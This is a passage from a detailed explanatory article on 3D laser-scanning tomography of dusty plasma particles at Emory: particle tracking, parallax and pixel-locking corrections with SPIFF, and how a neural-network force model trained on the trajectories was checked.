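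The resulting curve was close to a sawtooth. Over a large central part of the cycle, the height increased linearly with time, with slope s. In the figures in Yu's dissertation, a drive voltage of 300 millivolts gave a slope of 9.29 millimetres per cycle at 200 scans per second and 9.38 at 500. These differ by 1%, so the scan rate can be changed without greatly altering the sweep.

The slope was proportional to the drive voltage:

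s = 3.2 mm per cycle for every 100 mV

A sweep of 4 millimetres therefore needs about 125 millivolts. The rule is approximate, since at 300 millivolts it gives 9.6 millimetres, 2 to 3% more than the measured slopes give. It also applies only to a mirror 500 millimetres away, because the same turn of a more distant mirror would move the sheet further.

A 3% error in the slope would have little effect on the force laws. It would stretch or shrink all the heights by the same proportion, so a gap of 0.4 millimetres would be wrong by 0.012 millimetres. The particles would stay in the same order, and their average heights would still serve as size identifiers. A curved section of the sweep would do more harm, because it would distort some heights more than others.

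### The turning points

Curved sections are unavoidable because the mirror has mass and cannot reverse direction instantly. Yu and Burton say this inertia was the main limit on earlier tomography of dusty plasmas, which mostly ran at about one scan per second or less and reached 15 at most. For a sweep of a given height and shape, the mirror's acceleration grows with the square of the scan rate, so going from 15 to 200 scans per second multiplies it by almost 180. A shorter sweep requires less acceleration, which is another reason to keep the particles in a thin layer.

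Near the turning points, the sheet no longer rises at a constant speed, so the formula for the height of a slice fails. The team's software discards the first two and last two images in each group of 20 for this reason. The remaining 16 slices, spaced 0.2 millimetres apart, cover about 3 millimetres, which is enough for a layer 1 millimetre thick if the sweep is centred on it. A particle that strayed into the discarded part would be missing from that scan.

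The sheet lights each particle a second time on its way back down. Discarding the end images removes these extra flashes as long as the whole return happens during those images. In the apparatus for swimming animals, the return took 6% of each scanning period. The four images that the Emory software discards take up 20% of the cycle.

### Exposure and focus

A faster scan leaves less light in each image. The exposure cannot last longer than the interval between images, which is 1 millisecond at 1,000 images per second and 0.125 milliseconds at 8,000. The team always used the longest exposure the camera rate allowed.

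Raising the scan rate from 50 to 200 scans per second moves the sheet past each particle four times as fast, so the particle scatters a quarter as much light in each scan. Doubling the number of slices splits that light among more images. With the same laser and sweep height, a particle's brightest image at the force-law settings receives about 13% of the light it would at the 2022 settings (calculated from the shares above), which is why the method needs such a powerful laser.

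Short exposures prevent motion blur. A particle circling 3 millimetres from the centre moves about 0.005 millimetres, or a tenth of a pixel, in 0.125 milliseconds.

The particles also have to stay in focus as they move up and down. Yu and Burton report that the depth of field, the range of distances over which the lens gives a sharp image, was larger than the particles' usual vertical movement. They focused the camera sharply, so each particle produced a spot about two pixels wide.

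Such small spots encourage pixel-locking, a tracking error that pulls measured positions towards whole-pixel values. Experimenters can reduce it by putting the camera slightly out of focus, which spreads each spot over more pixels. *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* explains that the team could not do this because the exposures were so short that the spots would have been too dim. The team had to correct the error afterwards with statistics.

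### Whether the laser pushes the particles

Light carries momentum, so a strong laser pushes on the particles it hits. Yu and Burton call the net force negligible once the beam is spread into a sheet and swept up and down, but they don't give a value for it.

A rough estimate is possible. Suppose that all 2.5 watts reach the particles in a sheet 20 millimetres wide that sweeps over 4 millimetres. The average intensity I is then about 31,000 watts per square metre. If a 12.8-micrometre sphere absorbs all the light that strikes its cross-section A, the average force is

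F = I A / c ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ N

where c is the speed of light. This is less than a thousandth of the sphere's weight. It would accelerate the sphere by about 8 millimetres per second squared, compared with about 470 for a particle circling 3 millimetres from the centre in half a second. The push is therefore a little under 2% of the main horizontal force. For the smallest spheres, which have more surface for their mass, it would be nearly 3%.

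The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more, since it depends on the sheet's width and on how much light the plastic absorbs or reflects. But a push of this size is unlikely to distort the forces the model learns between particles. The push always acts along the beam and does not depend on where the other particles are, so it would be included in the model's force from the surroundings.

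## Turning images into trajectories

The 15-particle force-law run produced about 395,000 camera images. Many of these must have been blank, because the particles occupied only about 1 millimetre of a 4-millimetre sweep. The team's software reduced the images to a table of each particle's position every 0.005 seconds. The x and y axes are horizontal, with y pointing along the laser beam away from the mirror, and z is height.

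The software works in this order:

1. Group the images into scans and discard those taken while the mirror was turning round.
2. Find the bright spots in each scan, which give a rough position for each particle.
3. Link the positions from scan to scan, so that each particle has a continuous path.
4. Correct the positions for the geometry of the laser and the camera.
5. Interpolate the positions to a common time.

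### Grouping the images

Yu and Burton's code divides the video into scans of 20 images and drops the distorted ones at each end. It must detect which image starts a scan, because a recording can begin at any point in the mirror's cycle. If each group started halfway up a sweep, it would contain the top half of that sweep followed by the bottom half of the next, and the highest particles would appear below the lowest ones. The code would also discard good images from the middle of the sweep and keep the distorted ones from the turning points.

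### Finding and linking the particles

The team finds the particles with Trackpy, an open-source Python package that locates blob-like features in images and follows them through time. Yu and Burton wrote an extension that treats all the slices of a scan as one three-dimensional image. Each particle appears as a blob in this image, and the blob's brightness-weighted centre gives its rough position, written x′, y′, z′ to distinguish it from the corrected position x, y, z.

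A three-dimensional scan separates particles that would overlap in an ordinary photograph. If one particle is 0.5 millimetres directly above another, a camera pointing down records a single spot. In a scan with slices 0.1 millimetres apart, the two particles are brightest five slices apart and form separate blobs.

Trackpy locates the particles in each scan separately, then matches positions in one scan with positions in the next. It matches them using the Crocker–Grier algorithm, which, according to Trackpy's *A Pure python implementation of Crocker-Grier* (2016), chooses the links that minimize the sum of the squared displacements.

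For example, suppose that two particles are on a line at 0 and 0.30 millimetres, and both move 0.20 millimetres to the right before the next scan. Their new positions are 0.20 and 0.50. The particle that started at 0.30 is now 0.20 millimetres away, but the other particle's new position is only 0.10 millimetres from where it started. A rule that linked every particle to the nearest new position would therefore send both particles to 0.20. The Crocker–Grier algorithm compares complete sets of links instead:

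correct links: 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.08

swapped links: 0.50² + 0.10² = 0.26

The correct links have the smaller sum, so the algorithm chooses them.

A displacement of 0.20 millimetres is realistic. At 200 scans per second, a particle that circles 3 millimetres from the centre twice a second moves 0.19 millimetres between scans. At 50 scans per second, it would move 0.75 millimetres, more than twice the smallest separation the team used to fit its force law (both displacements are calculated here). Fast scanning therefore makes the links more reliable, although close encounters remain the hardest case.

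The number of particles is not a problem in itself, since Trackpy's developers describe the package as suitable for a few hundred to a few thousand features per frame.

After this initial tracking, the code also applies SPIFF, a statistical correction for pixel-locking.

### Correcting for the spread of the laser sheet

The rough height z′ is the height of the laser sheet at the centre of the electrode, where the team calibrated it. The height is slightly different elsewhere because the sheet pivots at the mirror and its positions during a sweep spread apart with distance from the mirror. When the sheet tilts upwards, a particle on the far side of the centre is higher than z′, and one on the near side is lower.

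The correction follows from similar triangles. Let y₀ be the distance from the mirror to the centre, 500 millimetres, and measure heights from the level of the mirror. The sheet is straight, so its height grows in proportion to its distance from the mirror:

z / (y₀ + y) = z′ / y₀

The true y is not yet known at this stage, so the code uses the measured y′ in its place:

z = z′ (y₀ + y′) / y₀

For a particle with y′ = 10 mm and z′ = 1 mm,

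z = 1 × (510 / 500) = 1.020 mm

so the correction is 20 micrometres. Using y′ instead of y changes this result by only about 0.04 micrometres (calculated here).

### Correcting for parallax

The horizontal positions need a similar correction. A particle above the central plane is closer to the camera, so it appears further from the middle of the image than it is. The camera's height above the centre of the particles, z₀, is 525 millimetres.

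A straight line from the camera through the particle meets the central plane at the apparent position y′. Similar triangles give

y′ / z₀ = y / (z₀ − z)

and therefore

y = y′ (z₀ − z) / z₀

x = x′ (z₀ − z) / z₀

These formulas need the true height, so the code corrects z first. For the same particle,

y = 10 × (525 − 1.02) / 525 = 9.981 mm

which is a correction of 19 micrometres.

In this example each correction is about two-fifths of a pixel. Both are proportional to the height multiplied by a horizontal distance from the centre, so they are much smaller in a compact cloud. For a particle 3 millimetres from the centre and 0.2 millimetres above the central plane, which is typical of the movements in Yu and Burton's experiment with the magnet, each correction is about 1 micrometre (calculated from the same formulas).

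### How an uncorrected error shows up

Yu and Burton checked the parallax correction by looking at the frequencies in a particle's motion. A Fourier transform separates a record of motion into its frequencies, and a regular movement appears as a peak. In one recording, a particle moved back and forth horizontally about 0.6 times a second and bobbed up and down about 3.9 times a second. Its horizontal record should have had a peak at 0.6 hertz, but before the correction it also had small peaks at about 3.3 and 4.5 hertz.

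Parallax accounts for both. Suppose that the true motion is

y = A cos(ω_y t + φ)

z = B cos(ω_z t)

where A and B are the sizes of the two movements, ω_y and ω_z their angular frequencies and φ a difference in phase. Because z is much smaller than z₀, the apparent position is approximately

y′ = y + yz / z₀

The extra term contains two cosines multiplied together. A standard trigonometric identity turns this product into a sum:

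cos a cos b = ½ [cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)]

The error is therefore

yz / z₀ = (AB / 2z₀) × [cos((ω_z − ω_y)t − φ) + cos((ω_z + ω_y)t + φ)]

It consists of two waves, one at the difference between the two frequencies and one at their sum:

3.9 − 0.6 = 3.3 Hz

3.9 + 0.6 = 4.5 Hz

After the correction, both peaks disappeared, and so did the correlation between the particle's height and the part of the horizontal record above 2.5 hertz. The correction depends only on the measured distance to the camera, so the researchers had no constant they could adjust to remove the peaks.

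These errors matter because acceleration grows with the square of the frequency. In the 11-particle run, the particles moved about 10 millimetres horizontally and 1 millimetre vertically, at roughly these frequencies. Each false wave would be about 0.01 millimetres high, a thousandth of the real horizontal motion, but together the waves would add a false acceleration of up to 8% of the real one (calculated from these figures).

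The false acceleration could also be mistaken for a real effect. A particle's charge changes with its height, so the strength of the horizontal trap should vary as the particle bobs, which would produce waves at the same two frequencies. Uncorrected parallax would therefore have looked like a dependence of horizontal forces on height, which the force-law study was designed to measure.

The fanning of the laser sheet should produce the same pair of false peaks in the vertical record, because the resulting error also depends on y multiplied by z. Yu and Burton present the test only for the horizontal positions. Height errors matter less for the force laws, because the heights are used as an input and not to calculate accelerations.

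### Putting the positions on a common clock

The sheet lights low particles before high ones, so the time between a particle's successive positions varies as the particle moves up and down. The software therefore interpolates every position to the time at the middle of its scan.

In the force-law runs a scan lasted 5 milliseconds and a slice 0.125 milliseconds. Suppose that the sheet lights a particle 2.0 milliseconds after the start of a scan, at x = 1.000 millimetres. The particle rises slightly, so in the next scan the sheet lights it one slice later, 7.125 milliseconds after the start of the first, at x = 1.195 millimetres. The middle of the first scan is at 2.5 milliseconds, and a straight line between the two positions gives

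x = 1.000 + 0.195 × (0.5 / 5.125) = 1.019 mm

A straight line between scans is accurate enough for a particle circling 3 millimetres from the centre twice a second, because it departs from the curved path by at most about 1.5 micrometres (calculated here).

In that run this step matters more than the parallax correction. A typical particle bobbed about 0.17 millimetres either side of its average height, so the time at which it was photographed shifted by about 0.2 milliseconds either way. If it was also circling at the speed above, its horizontal position would be wrong by up to 8 micrometres. At 25 oscillations per second, that error would add a false acceleration about 40% as large as the real one (again calculated from the published figures). The team's learning method would smooth out most of this error, because it compares forces with accelerations over a time window that covers two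 vertical oscillations. Velocities or accelerations calculated directly from the positions would not get this smoothing.

A timing error also mixes vertical and horizontal motion, so it would create peaks at 3.3 and 4.5 hertz in the recording that Yu and Burton tested. Those peaks were absent after correction, which suggests that the timing was right as well.

### Two demonstration runs

Yu and Burton demonstrated the method on the two clouds described earlier. The first had 11 particles at 0.1 pascal without the magnet and was scanned 50 times a second. The second had 15 particles at 1.0 pascal with the magnet and was scanned 200 times a second. In both cases, the software followed every particle for more than 10,000 scans without losing any or mistaking one for another.

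At those scan rates, 10,000 scans last 200 seconds for the group of 11 particles and 50 seconds for the group of 15. At half a second per turn, the particles driven by the magnet would have circled the centre about 100 times in those 50 seconds.

The researchers used a single camera, so they had no independent record of which particle was which. But if the tracking confused two particles of different mass, the error would be noticeable because each track would suddenly start moving around the other's average height.

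### What the third dimension showed

The 15-particle run included the pair described earlier, in which the heavier particle floated about half a millimetre lower and stayed nearer the centre. To see whether this difference lasted, Yu and Burton divided the recording into windows of 1.65 seconds, about three turns around the centre, and measured how widely each particle moved horizontally in each window. The higher particle always moved more than the group average, and the lower one always moved less.

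The vertical motion was less steady. The lower particle generally bobbed less than average, but its vertical movements grew during the last 5 seconds of the recording, a change that a camera looking straight down would not have shown.

The clearest pattern was in how often the particles bobbed up and down. Smaller particles bobbed more frequently, and a particle's average height was more closely related to this frequency than to the size of its vertical movements.

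The frequency reveals how sharply the upward electric force changes with height. At a particle's resting height this force equals its weight, mg. For small movements, the force changes by mω² per unit of height, where ω is the angular frequency of the bobbing. Dividing one by the other removes the mass:

fractional change in force per unit of height = ω² / g

The reported frequencies imply that the upward force changes by about 25% for every 0.1 millimetres of height at 25 oscillations per second, but by only 0.6% at 3.9 per second. The particles in the magnet experiment were therefore in a much steeper part of the sheath, or in a much steeper sheath, than those at 0.1 pascal.

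The frequency alone cannot separate the electric field from the charge, since the force is the product of the two and both vary with height. Yu later found a way round this with the force-law data. He first used the learned forces between particles to estimate each particle's charge q at different heights. At each height he included only particles that had spent enough time around it. He then combined two equations for each particle at its average height:

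mg = Eq

mω² = −(E′q + Eq′)

Here E and q are the sizes of the field and the charge, and a prime now denotes the rate of change with height. With the mass, charge and frequency known, the first equation gives the field and the second gives its slope.

According to Yu's results, the charge stopped falling with height at z = 0.26 millimetres, which he took as the upper edge of the sheath. The field dropped sharply near that edge. The slopes he calculated also matched the differences in field between one particle and the next, though the calculation did not require this.

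Yu regards this as strong evidence that the model had learned real physics. It supports the finding on how charge varies with height, but it cannot confirm the overall amount of charge. If every charge were doubled, the calculated fields and slopes would all be halved and still agree with each other.

### The resulting dataset

The table for the 15-particle force-law run covers 49.4 seconds at 200 positions per second for each particle. That comes to

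49.4 × 200 = 9,880 scans

9,880 × 15 = 148,200 positions

or about 445,000 coordinates.

Before training the neural network, the team added each particle's size identifier to the table, with the same value in every row for that particle.

The team then rearranged the table so that the program could calculate forces quickly. To predict one particle's acceleration at one moment, the model uses the positions and size identifiers of all 15 particles at 15 successive times:

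15 particles × 15 times × 4 values = 900 numbers

Repeating this for every particle and every usable moment expands the table to about 133 million numbers (calculated from the published dimensions). The expanded table contains no new measurements, because the overlapping time windows repeat the same positions.

When Yu and Burton published the tracking method in 2023, they included their tracking code and two sample movies, and offered the data on request. Yu and colleagues later made the data for the force-law study public on GitHub. The repository contains the three-dimensional trajectories from all five experiments, the trajectories from their simulation and the machine-learning code.

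The list does not include the original camera images, so other researchers cannot use the repository to check how the team found and linked the particles. They can still retrain the model or try a different way of inferring forces.

Of the eight movies that accompany the force-law paper, five show the experiments used for the force laws, one shows the simulation, and two show rotating crystals of six and nine particles. Nine particles could therefore either form a crystal or keep moving past each other, as they did in the smallest of the five force-law runs.

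## Finding positions to a fraction of a pixel

In the 2022 experiments with one and two particles, each camera pixel covered 51 micrometres. An undisturbed particle jiggled by only about 50 micrometres, so positions recorded to the nearest pixel would have shown almost no motion. The team located each particle much more precisely by measuring how its light spread over neighbouring pixels.

### The centre of a blurred spot

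A particle is much smaller than a pixel, but its light forms a spot about two pixels wide on the camera's sensor. Trackpy averages the positions of the pixels in the spot, giving brighter pixels more weight. The result is called the centroid. Suppose that one row of pixels records these brightnesses:

| Pixel | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2 | 16 | 42 | 33 | 7 |

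The brightnesses add up to 100, so the centroid is

(10×2 + 11×16 + 12×42 + 13×33 + 14×7) / 100 = 12.27

Whole numbers mark the centres of pixels, so the particle is 0.27 pixels, or about 14 micrometres, to the right of the centre of pixel 12. If it moves slightly further right, pixel 13 brightens, pixel 11 dims and the centroid moves too.

The software finds heights in the same way, by averaging over neighbouring slices instead of pixels.

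### Why positions lock to pixels

The centroid is accurate only if the average includes all the light. Tracking software usually adds up the pixels inside a small window around the brightest one, and misses any light outside it. If the window in the example were three pixels wide, the result would be

(11×16 + 12×42 + 13×33) / 91 = 12.19

The measured position has shifted by 0.08 pixels, or about 4 micrometres, towards the middle of pixel 12. The window is centred on pixel 12, but the centre of the spot is to the right of the pixel's middle, so the window cuts off more light on the right than on the left. If the particle were to the left of the middle, the measured position would shift to the right instead. This shift towards the middle of the brightest pixel is called pixel-locking.

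Small spots are especially prone to pixel-locking because they cover few pixels. A spot that fits inside a single pixel gives the same position wherever it lies in that pixel. Yu and Burton describe pixel-locking as a significant problem when a spot is about as wide as a pixel. Yifat, Sule and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis and correction of errors in nanoscale particle tracking*, found severe errors when the spot or the window was two to four pixels across.

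Pixel-locking can't be seen in a single measurement, but it is easy to detect in thousands. A particle that wanders across several pixels is no more likely to be at the middle of a pixel than anywhere else in it, so the decimal parts of its measured positions should be evenly spread. The histogram in *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* instead shows them clustered around whole numbers.

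Locking also distorts the distances and directions between particles, which any force law depends on. Yifat and colleagues simulated images of two silver nanoparticles about five pixels apart. The measured separations bunched around certain values, and angles near 5 degrees were missing. If both particles lock to pixel centres, the second can be level with the first or one pixel higher, so the measured angle can be 0 or 11 degrees but nothing in between (calculated here). The closest pairs that the Emory team used to fit its force law were 0.3 millimetres apart, or about six pixels at the 2022 pixel size, so uncorrected locking could have caused similar gaps.

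### Correcting the positions with SPIFF

SPIFF, the single-pixel interior filling function, starts from the assumption that the true positions are evenly spread within a pixel. Any unevenness in the histogram must then come from the tracking. The correction spreads out the crowded part of the histogram until the whole of it is flat. For a position measured at a distance x_E to the right of a pixel's middle, the corrected distance is

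x_T = ∫ P(x) dx, from 0 to x_E

where P is the histogram, scaled so that its total area is 1. In other words, the corrected distance equals the fraction of all positions that lie between the middle and x_E. Positions to the left of the middle are treated in the same way.

In the example above, the three-pixel window gave a distance of 0.19. Without locking, 19% of all positions would lie between 0 and 0.19. If the histogram shows that 27% do, SPIFF moves the particle to 0.27, its true position.

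The assumption holds if the particle moves enough. If its positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of only half a pixel, their decimal parts are evenly spread to within about 1.5%. The horizontal jiggling in the 2022 experiments was probably large enough. The vertical jiggling was smaller than the team could resolve, so a single particle's heights would have clustered even with perfect tracking, and the team could not have used a histogram of them to tell tracking error from real position.

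Yifat and colleagues tested SPIFF on simulated images with known particle positions. The average error was 0.30 pixels with a three-pixel window and 0.19 with a five-pixel window. SPIFF reduced both to 0.11. The correction worked less well for particles close together, partly because their spots overlapped and partly because such pairs were too rare to influence the histogram much. SPIFF also cannot recover a particle the software failed to find.

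### Why the team could not simply blur the image

Another remedy for pixel-locking is a larger window, which includes more of the particle's light but may also take in a neighbouring particle. When Yifat and colleagues tracked three silver particles held close together, the software found all three in 93% of images with a three-pixel window, but in only 33% with a fifteen-pixel one.

The Emory team could not defocus the camera to widen the spots, because its short exposures already left them faint. Doubling a spot's width would leave each pixel with about a quarter of the light (calculated here). Higher magnification also dims each pixel. Yifat and colleagues compared several magnifications and got more accurate positions from large, bright pixels with SPIFF than from small, dim ones without it.

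### The measured accuracy

After the SPIFF correction, the team estimated its errors in the 2022 experiments at about 4 micrometres horizontally and 16 micrometres vertically. Each is about 8% of the original grid spacing, which was 51 micrometres between pixels and 200 between slices.

The researchers checked this by filming artificial particles. They made digital movies of bright dots moving in one direction across a projection screen and recorded the screen with their camera, so that the dots looked about as large as real particles. Because they had programmed the paths, they could compare the tracked positions with the true ones. The test is good evidence for the horizontal figure but weaker evidence for the vertical one, because dots on a flat screen do not reproduce a laser sheet sweeping past a particle.

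These figures apply only to the 2022 settings. In their 2024 preprint, Yu and colleagues give no measured error for the force-law runs and refer readers to the earlier papers for the tracking method. The nearest equivalent is in their simulation, where they imitated tracking error by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 5 micrometres to the positions.

That value is plausible, but the force-law runs could have been better or worse. The slices were only 0.1 millimetres apart, which should have made the heights more precise. But fainter spots are harder to locate, and the faster scans left less light in each image. The smallest spheres also scatter roughly 40% as much light as the largest (calculated from their cross-sections).

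The simulated errors also followed a bell curve, the Gaussian distribution that most statistical methods assume. Pixel-locking produces errors that don't follow this distribution, and the 2022 study shows why that can matter even when the errors are small.

### Learning forces from random jiggling

In that study, the team tried to work out the forces on a particle from its random motion alone. Yu and Burton's *Infer dynamics in experimental dusty plasma trajectories by machine learning* describes this motion as less than 2 pixels, so an error of 4 micrometres was about 8% of the motion. In the force-law runs, the particles' horizontal spread was 1 to 2 millimetres, so the same error would be less than half a percent of the spread.

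The researchers described a single particle's horizontal motion as

acceleration = pull of the trap + swirling force − drag + random kicks

The equation has six unknowns. Three describe the horizontal trap: its average frequency, how much its stiffness varies with direction, and which direction is weakest. The others are the strength of the swirling force, the drag coefficient γ, and a number α that describes the random kicks from the surroundings. If α is 2, the kicks follow a bell curve. If α is lower, their distribution has heavy tails, so very large kicks are more common than in a bell curve.

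### How pixel-locking imitates large kicks

The distribution of a particle's velocities should depend on the kind of kicks it receives. For bell-curve kicks, the logarithm of the probability of a velocity v falls in proportion to v^p, with p equal to 2. As expected, p was well below 2 in a simulation with α = 1.8, but it was also well below 2 in a simulation with bell-curve kicks and pixel-locking, even after correction with SPIFF. The real recordings usually gave a p below 2 as well, and the researchers could not tell from this test whether the cause was unusual kicks or faulty tracking.

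Their recipe for simulating pixel-locking helps to explain the resemblance. They changed each true distance x from the middle of a pixel to

measured distance = ½ (2x)^k

and then added a small random error. The exponent k varied between simulations from 1, which means no locking, to 4. With k = 2, a particle that moves from 0.1 to 0.2 pixels appears to move from 0.02 to 0.08. One that moves from 0.4 to 0.5 appears to move from 0.32 to 0.50. Both really moved 0.1 pixels, but the second seems to have moved three times as far as the first. A particle drifting smoothly across the grid therefore seems to linger in the middle of each pixel and then jump to the next.

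SPIFF removes most of this distortion, but it also magnifies any random error near the middle of a pixel. Suppose a particle is 0.05 pixels from the middle. Locking reduces the measured distance to 0.005, and a random error of 0.02 raises it to 0.025. Undoing the locking then gives about 0.11, so the error has tripled to about 0.06. At a true distance of 0.4 pixels, the same random error shrinks to about 0.01. (These figures are calculated from the team's recipe.) The corrected positions therefore have a mixture of large and small errors, which has heavier tails than a single bell curve. The errors carry over into the velocities, and more strongly into the accelerations.

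Drift was the other problem, because the slow shifts in a particle's resting position were comparable in size to the jiggling itself.

### Training on imperfect data

The team solved this by training machine-learning models on simulated recordings with the same flaws as the real ones. Each of the 400,000 simulated recordings had its own randomly chosen values for the six unknowns and its own amount of drift and pixel-locking. The team applied SPIFF to the simulated positions just as it did to the real ones.

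A typical recording contained 15,000 to 100,000 time steps, or about 5 to 33 minutes of motion. Feeding all the positions into the models would have taken too much computing time, so the researchers summarized each recording in 132 numbers, called features. These included the main frequencies of the motion, the shape of the velocity distribution and how strongly the particle's position was related to its later position. They calculated 126 of the features by measuring 63 quantities twice, before and after filtering out slow drift and fast noise. The other six came from an initial analysis of the recording's length and the shape of the trap.

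They then trained two models, a neural network and a large set of decision trees, to predict the six unknowns from the features. They tested both on another 80,000 simulated recordings.

The researchers compared their machine-learning models with underdamped Langevin inference, an established method that estimates forces directly from a noisy path using a modified linear regression. When the simulated data had only Gaussian noise, with no pixel-locking or drift, the two approaches were about equally accurate. On the realistic simulations, the machine-learning models were two to three times more accurate at predicting the trap frequency and the drag. They were also about 1.5 times more accurate than the more traditional approach of fitting the frequencies in the motion.

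The difference was even greater on real recordings. The established method's values for the drag varied wildly, and some were negative, which would mean the gas was speeding the particle up.

The comparison somewhat favours machine learning, because the models were trained on hundreds of thousands of recordings with these flaws, while the established method needs no training. The models' 132 features also included the established method's estimates, which consistently ranked among the most useful. The researchers did not report the effects of pixel-locking and drift separately, so it is unclear which was more harmful.

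### Checking the predictions with a magnet

Good results on simulated data do not guarantee good results on real data, so the team measured some of the unknowns in another way. The researchers displaced a particle with the small magnet outside the chamber and watched it settle, which took more than 4 seconds. Along each axis of the trap, its position should follow

w(t) = A e^(−γt/2) cos(t √(ω² − γ²/4) + φ)

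where ω is the trap's angular frequency along that axis, and A and φ depend on how the particle started. The rate at which the swings die away gives the drag, and their timing gives the frequency.

The models predicted the drag and all three properties of the trap from the particles' undisturbed jiggling, and these predictions agreed with the measurements to within the expected errors. The drag also matched Epstein's law.

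The magnet provided no check on the other two unknowns, the swirling force and α, because the formula ignores random kicks and assumes no swirling force. The predicted swirling force was usually smaller than its margin of error. The models put α between 1.9 and 2 in most experiments, so the kicks were nearly Gaussian.

α tended to be lower when a particle jiggled more strongly, as if it were hotter. The team had rescaled every recording to the same size, so the models' input did not directly show how strong the jiggling was. Pixel-locking is also an unlikely explanation, since it should matter less when the motion covers more pixels. The pattern suggests the models detected real differences in the kicks, though the team could not confirm the source of those differences.

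### Two particles

The team repeated the process for pairs of particles, with another 400,000 simulated recordings and 227 features. This time they also estimated how quickly the repulsion between the two particles changes with distance. From that and the trap frequency, they calculated the particles' charge and screening length.

The estimated screening length was 1 to 2 millimetres. The charges agreed well with the orbital-motion-limited theory, which predicts 16,600 to 19,200 electrons for the 9.46-micrometre spheres and the larger charge given earlier for the 12.8-micrometre ones. Adding an ion wake to the force formula changed the results by only about 10%, but the researchers expected a much larger difference for particles at different heights. The errors in charge and screening length could be up to ten times larger than those in the trap frequency.

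The models could not predict α reliably for pairs, and the researchers again suspected pixel-locking. They analysed each pair by adding and subtracting the two particles' positions, and pixel-locking errors do not combine in the same way as random kicks.

They suggested that larger, more active groups of particles might avoid some of these difficulties, because the forces between the particles and from their surroundings would dominate the motion and random noise would matter less.

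## Checking that the data were good enough

Nobody knows the true forces between the particles, so the Emory team relied on three indirect checks of its results. It tested the model on parts of the recordings left out of training, calculated each particle's mass in two ways, and analysed a simulated plasma in which it had chosen the forces.

The model consists of three neural networks, one for each part of a particle's horizontal acceleration:

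| Network | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Force from another particle | Horizontal distance between the particles, both heights, both size identifiers |
| Force from the surroundings | The particle's horizontal position, height and size identifier |
| Drag from the gas | The particle's size identifier |

Yu and colleagues trained the three networks together, adjusting them until the sum of the three parts matched the measured acceleration. The recordings contain no separate measurement of any one part.

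### Predicting parts of the recording left out of training

The team cut each recording into ten consecutive stretches. It trained the model on nine of them and tested it on the tenth, leaving out a different stretch each time, which produced ten slightly different models of each run. In the 15-particle run, each test stretch lasted 4.94 seconds.

The score for each test is R², the share of the variance in measured acceleration that the model accounts for:

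R² = 1 − (average squared error / average squared acceleration)

A perfect model would score 1, and a model that always predicted zero acceleration would score 0. The table gives the average score for each run. The last column, √(1 − R²), is calculated from the scores and gives the typical error as a share of the typical acceleration.

| Particles | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9949 | 7.1% |
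| 10 | 0.9921 | 8.9% |
| 13 | 0.9912 | 9.4% |
| 15 | 0.9919 | 9.0% |
| 18 | 0.9963 | 6.1% |

Leaving out whole stretches is a harder test than leaving out random moments. Successive positions are only 0.005 seconds apart, so almost every randomly chosen moment would have a near copy in the training data. Leaving out whole stretches also tests for drift, because if the plasma had changed much during the recording, a model trained on the other nine stretches would have done badly on the first or the last.

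The scores are also good evidence that the tracking worked. During training, the team gave less weight to errors larger than about 2.5 times the typical size, because it suspected that some of them would be tracking mistakes. R² counts those errors at full weight. If one measured acceleration in a thousand had been wrong by three times the typical acceleration, that alone would have lowered R² by about 0.009 (calculated here). In the worst run, R² fell short of 1 by only that much in total, so mistakes that large must have been rarer than one in a thousand.

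The design of the networks made little difference. Yu reports that changing details such as the number of artificial neurons altered R² by only about 0.001. He had also mistyped the name of one mathematical function in the code, and found that the accidental choice worked as well as the intended one.

But every test stretch came from the same recording as the training data, with the same particles in the same plasma, so the scores don't measure how well a model trained on one run would predict another. The test data were also not fully held out, because each size identifier is an average over the whole recording, including the test stretch. This probably matters little, since leaving out a tenth of the recording would hardly change the average.

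### What "more than 99%" means

In the university's press release, Nemenman says, "We can describe these forces with an accuracy of more than 99%." This matches the R² scores, but R² uses squared errors, so an unexplained 1% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of 10% rather than 1%.

The score also applies only to the total acceleration. The force between particles is one part of that total, and its error could be proportionally larger. Suppose that this force accounted for a tenth of the variance in the 15-particle run and that all the model's error were in this part. Its typical error would then be 28%, although R² would still be 0.9919. (The one-tenth share is only an illustration.)

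A model's total force can be correct even when the separate forces that make it up are wrong. If all the particles circled the centre at a steady rate, like points on a wheel, the swirling force would push each particle forwards in proportion to its distance from the centre, and drag would hold it back in the same proportion. A model that doubled both forces would still give the correct total, so the team could not detect the mistake from the data. This is another reason why they needed irregular motion.

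Yu's dissertation compares the general problem to ancient astronomy. Astronomers predicted the planets' movements well with circles upon circles, known as epicycles, but they had put the Earth at the centre.

Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by giving each network only the information it needed. The network for the force between particles receives the distance between them but not their horizontal positions, so it cannot reproduce a force that depends on where a pair is in the trap. The drag network receives only the size identifier, and the model multiplies its output by the particle's velocity. These restrictions help separate the parts, but the team still needed a way to test whether the separation had worked.

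### Two ways to find a particle's mass

For that test, the team used two of the networks to calculate the same quantity. The drag network gives each particle a drag coefficient γ. Epstein's law turns this into a diameter d, and the density of the plastic turns the diameter into a mass:

d = 12.2 P / γ

m = (π/6) × (1,510 kg/m³) × d³

At 0.75 pascals, the pressure of the 15-particle run, a drag coefficient of 0.715 per second corresponds to a particle diameter of 12.8 micrometres and a mass of about 1.66 nanograms. A coefficient of 1.14 per second corresponds to about 8 micrometres and 0.4 nanograms. If the network overestimated the drag by 5%, the mass would be 14% too low (all calculated from the formulas).

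The other method uses the forces between particles. Two particles at the same height should push on each other equally, so the lighter one accelerates more:

mass of A × acceleration of A = mass of B × acceleration of B

In the pair described earlier, the lighter particle's acceleration was 2.6 times the heavier one's. Multiplying the heavier particle's curve by this factor made it match the lighter one's over the range of separations. The team then fitted the screened force formula to every pair in a run at once, which gave a mass and a charge for every particle.

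These fits give only relative masses, so the team set the scale using the manufacturer's average of 1.65 nanograms for the largest spheres. This fixes only one average, and the other masses could still differ from those calculated from drag, so the test isn't circular. The drag method doesn't need the manufacturer's figure, but it depends on the gas pressure and the constant in Epstein's law.

Yu and colleagues describe the agreement between the two sets of masses as excellent. This agreement is strong evidence that the model separated drag from the forces between particles. If the model had given twice the true drag, as in the example of steady circling, the masses calculated from the drag would have been too small by a factor of eight.

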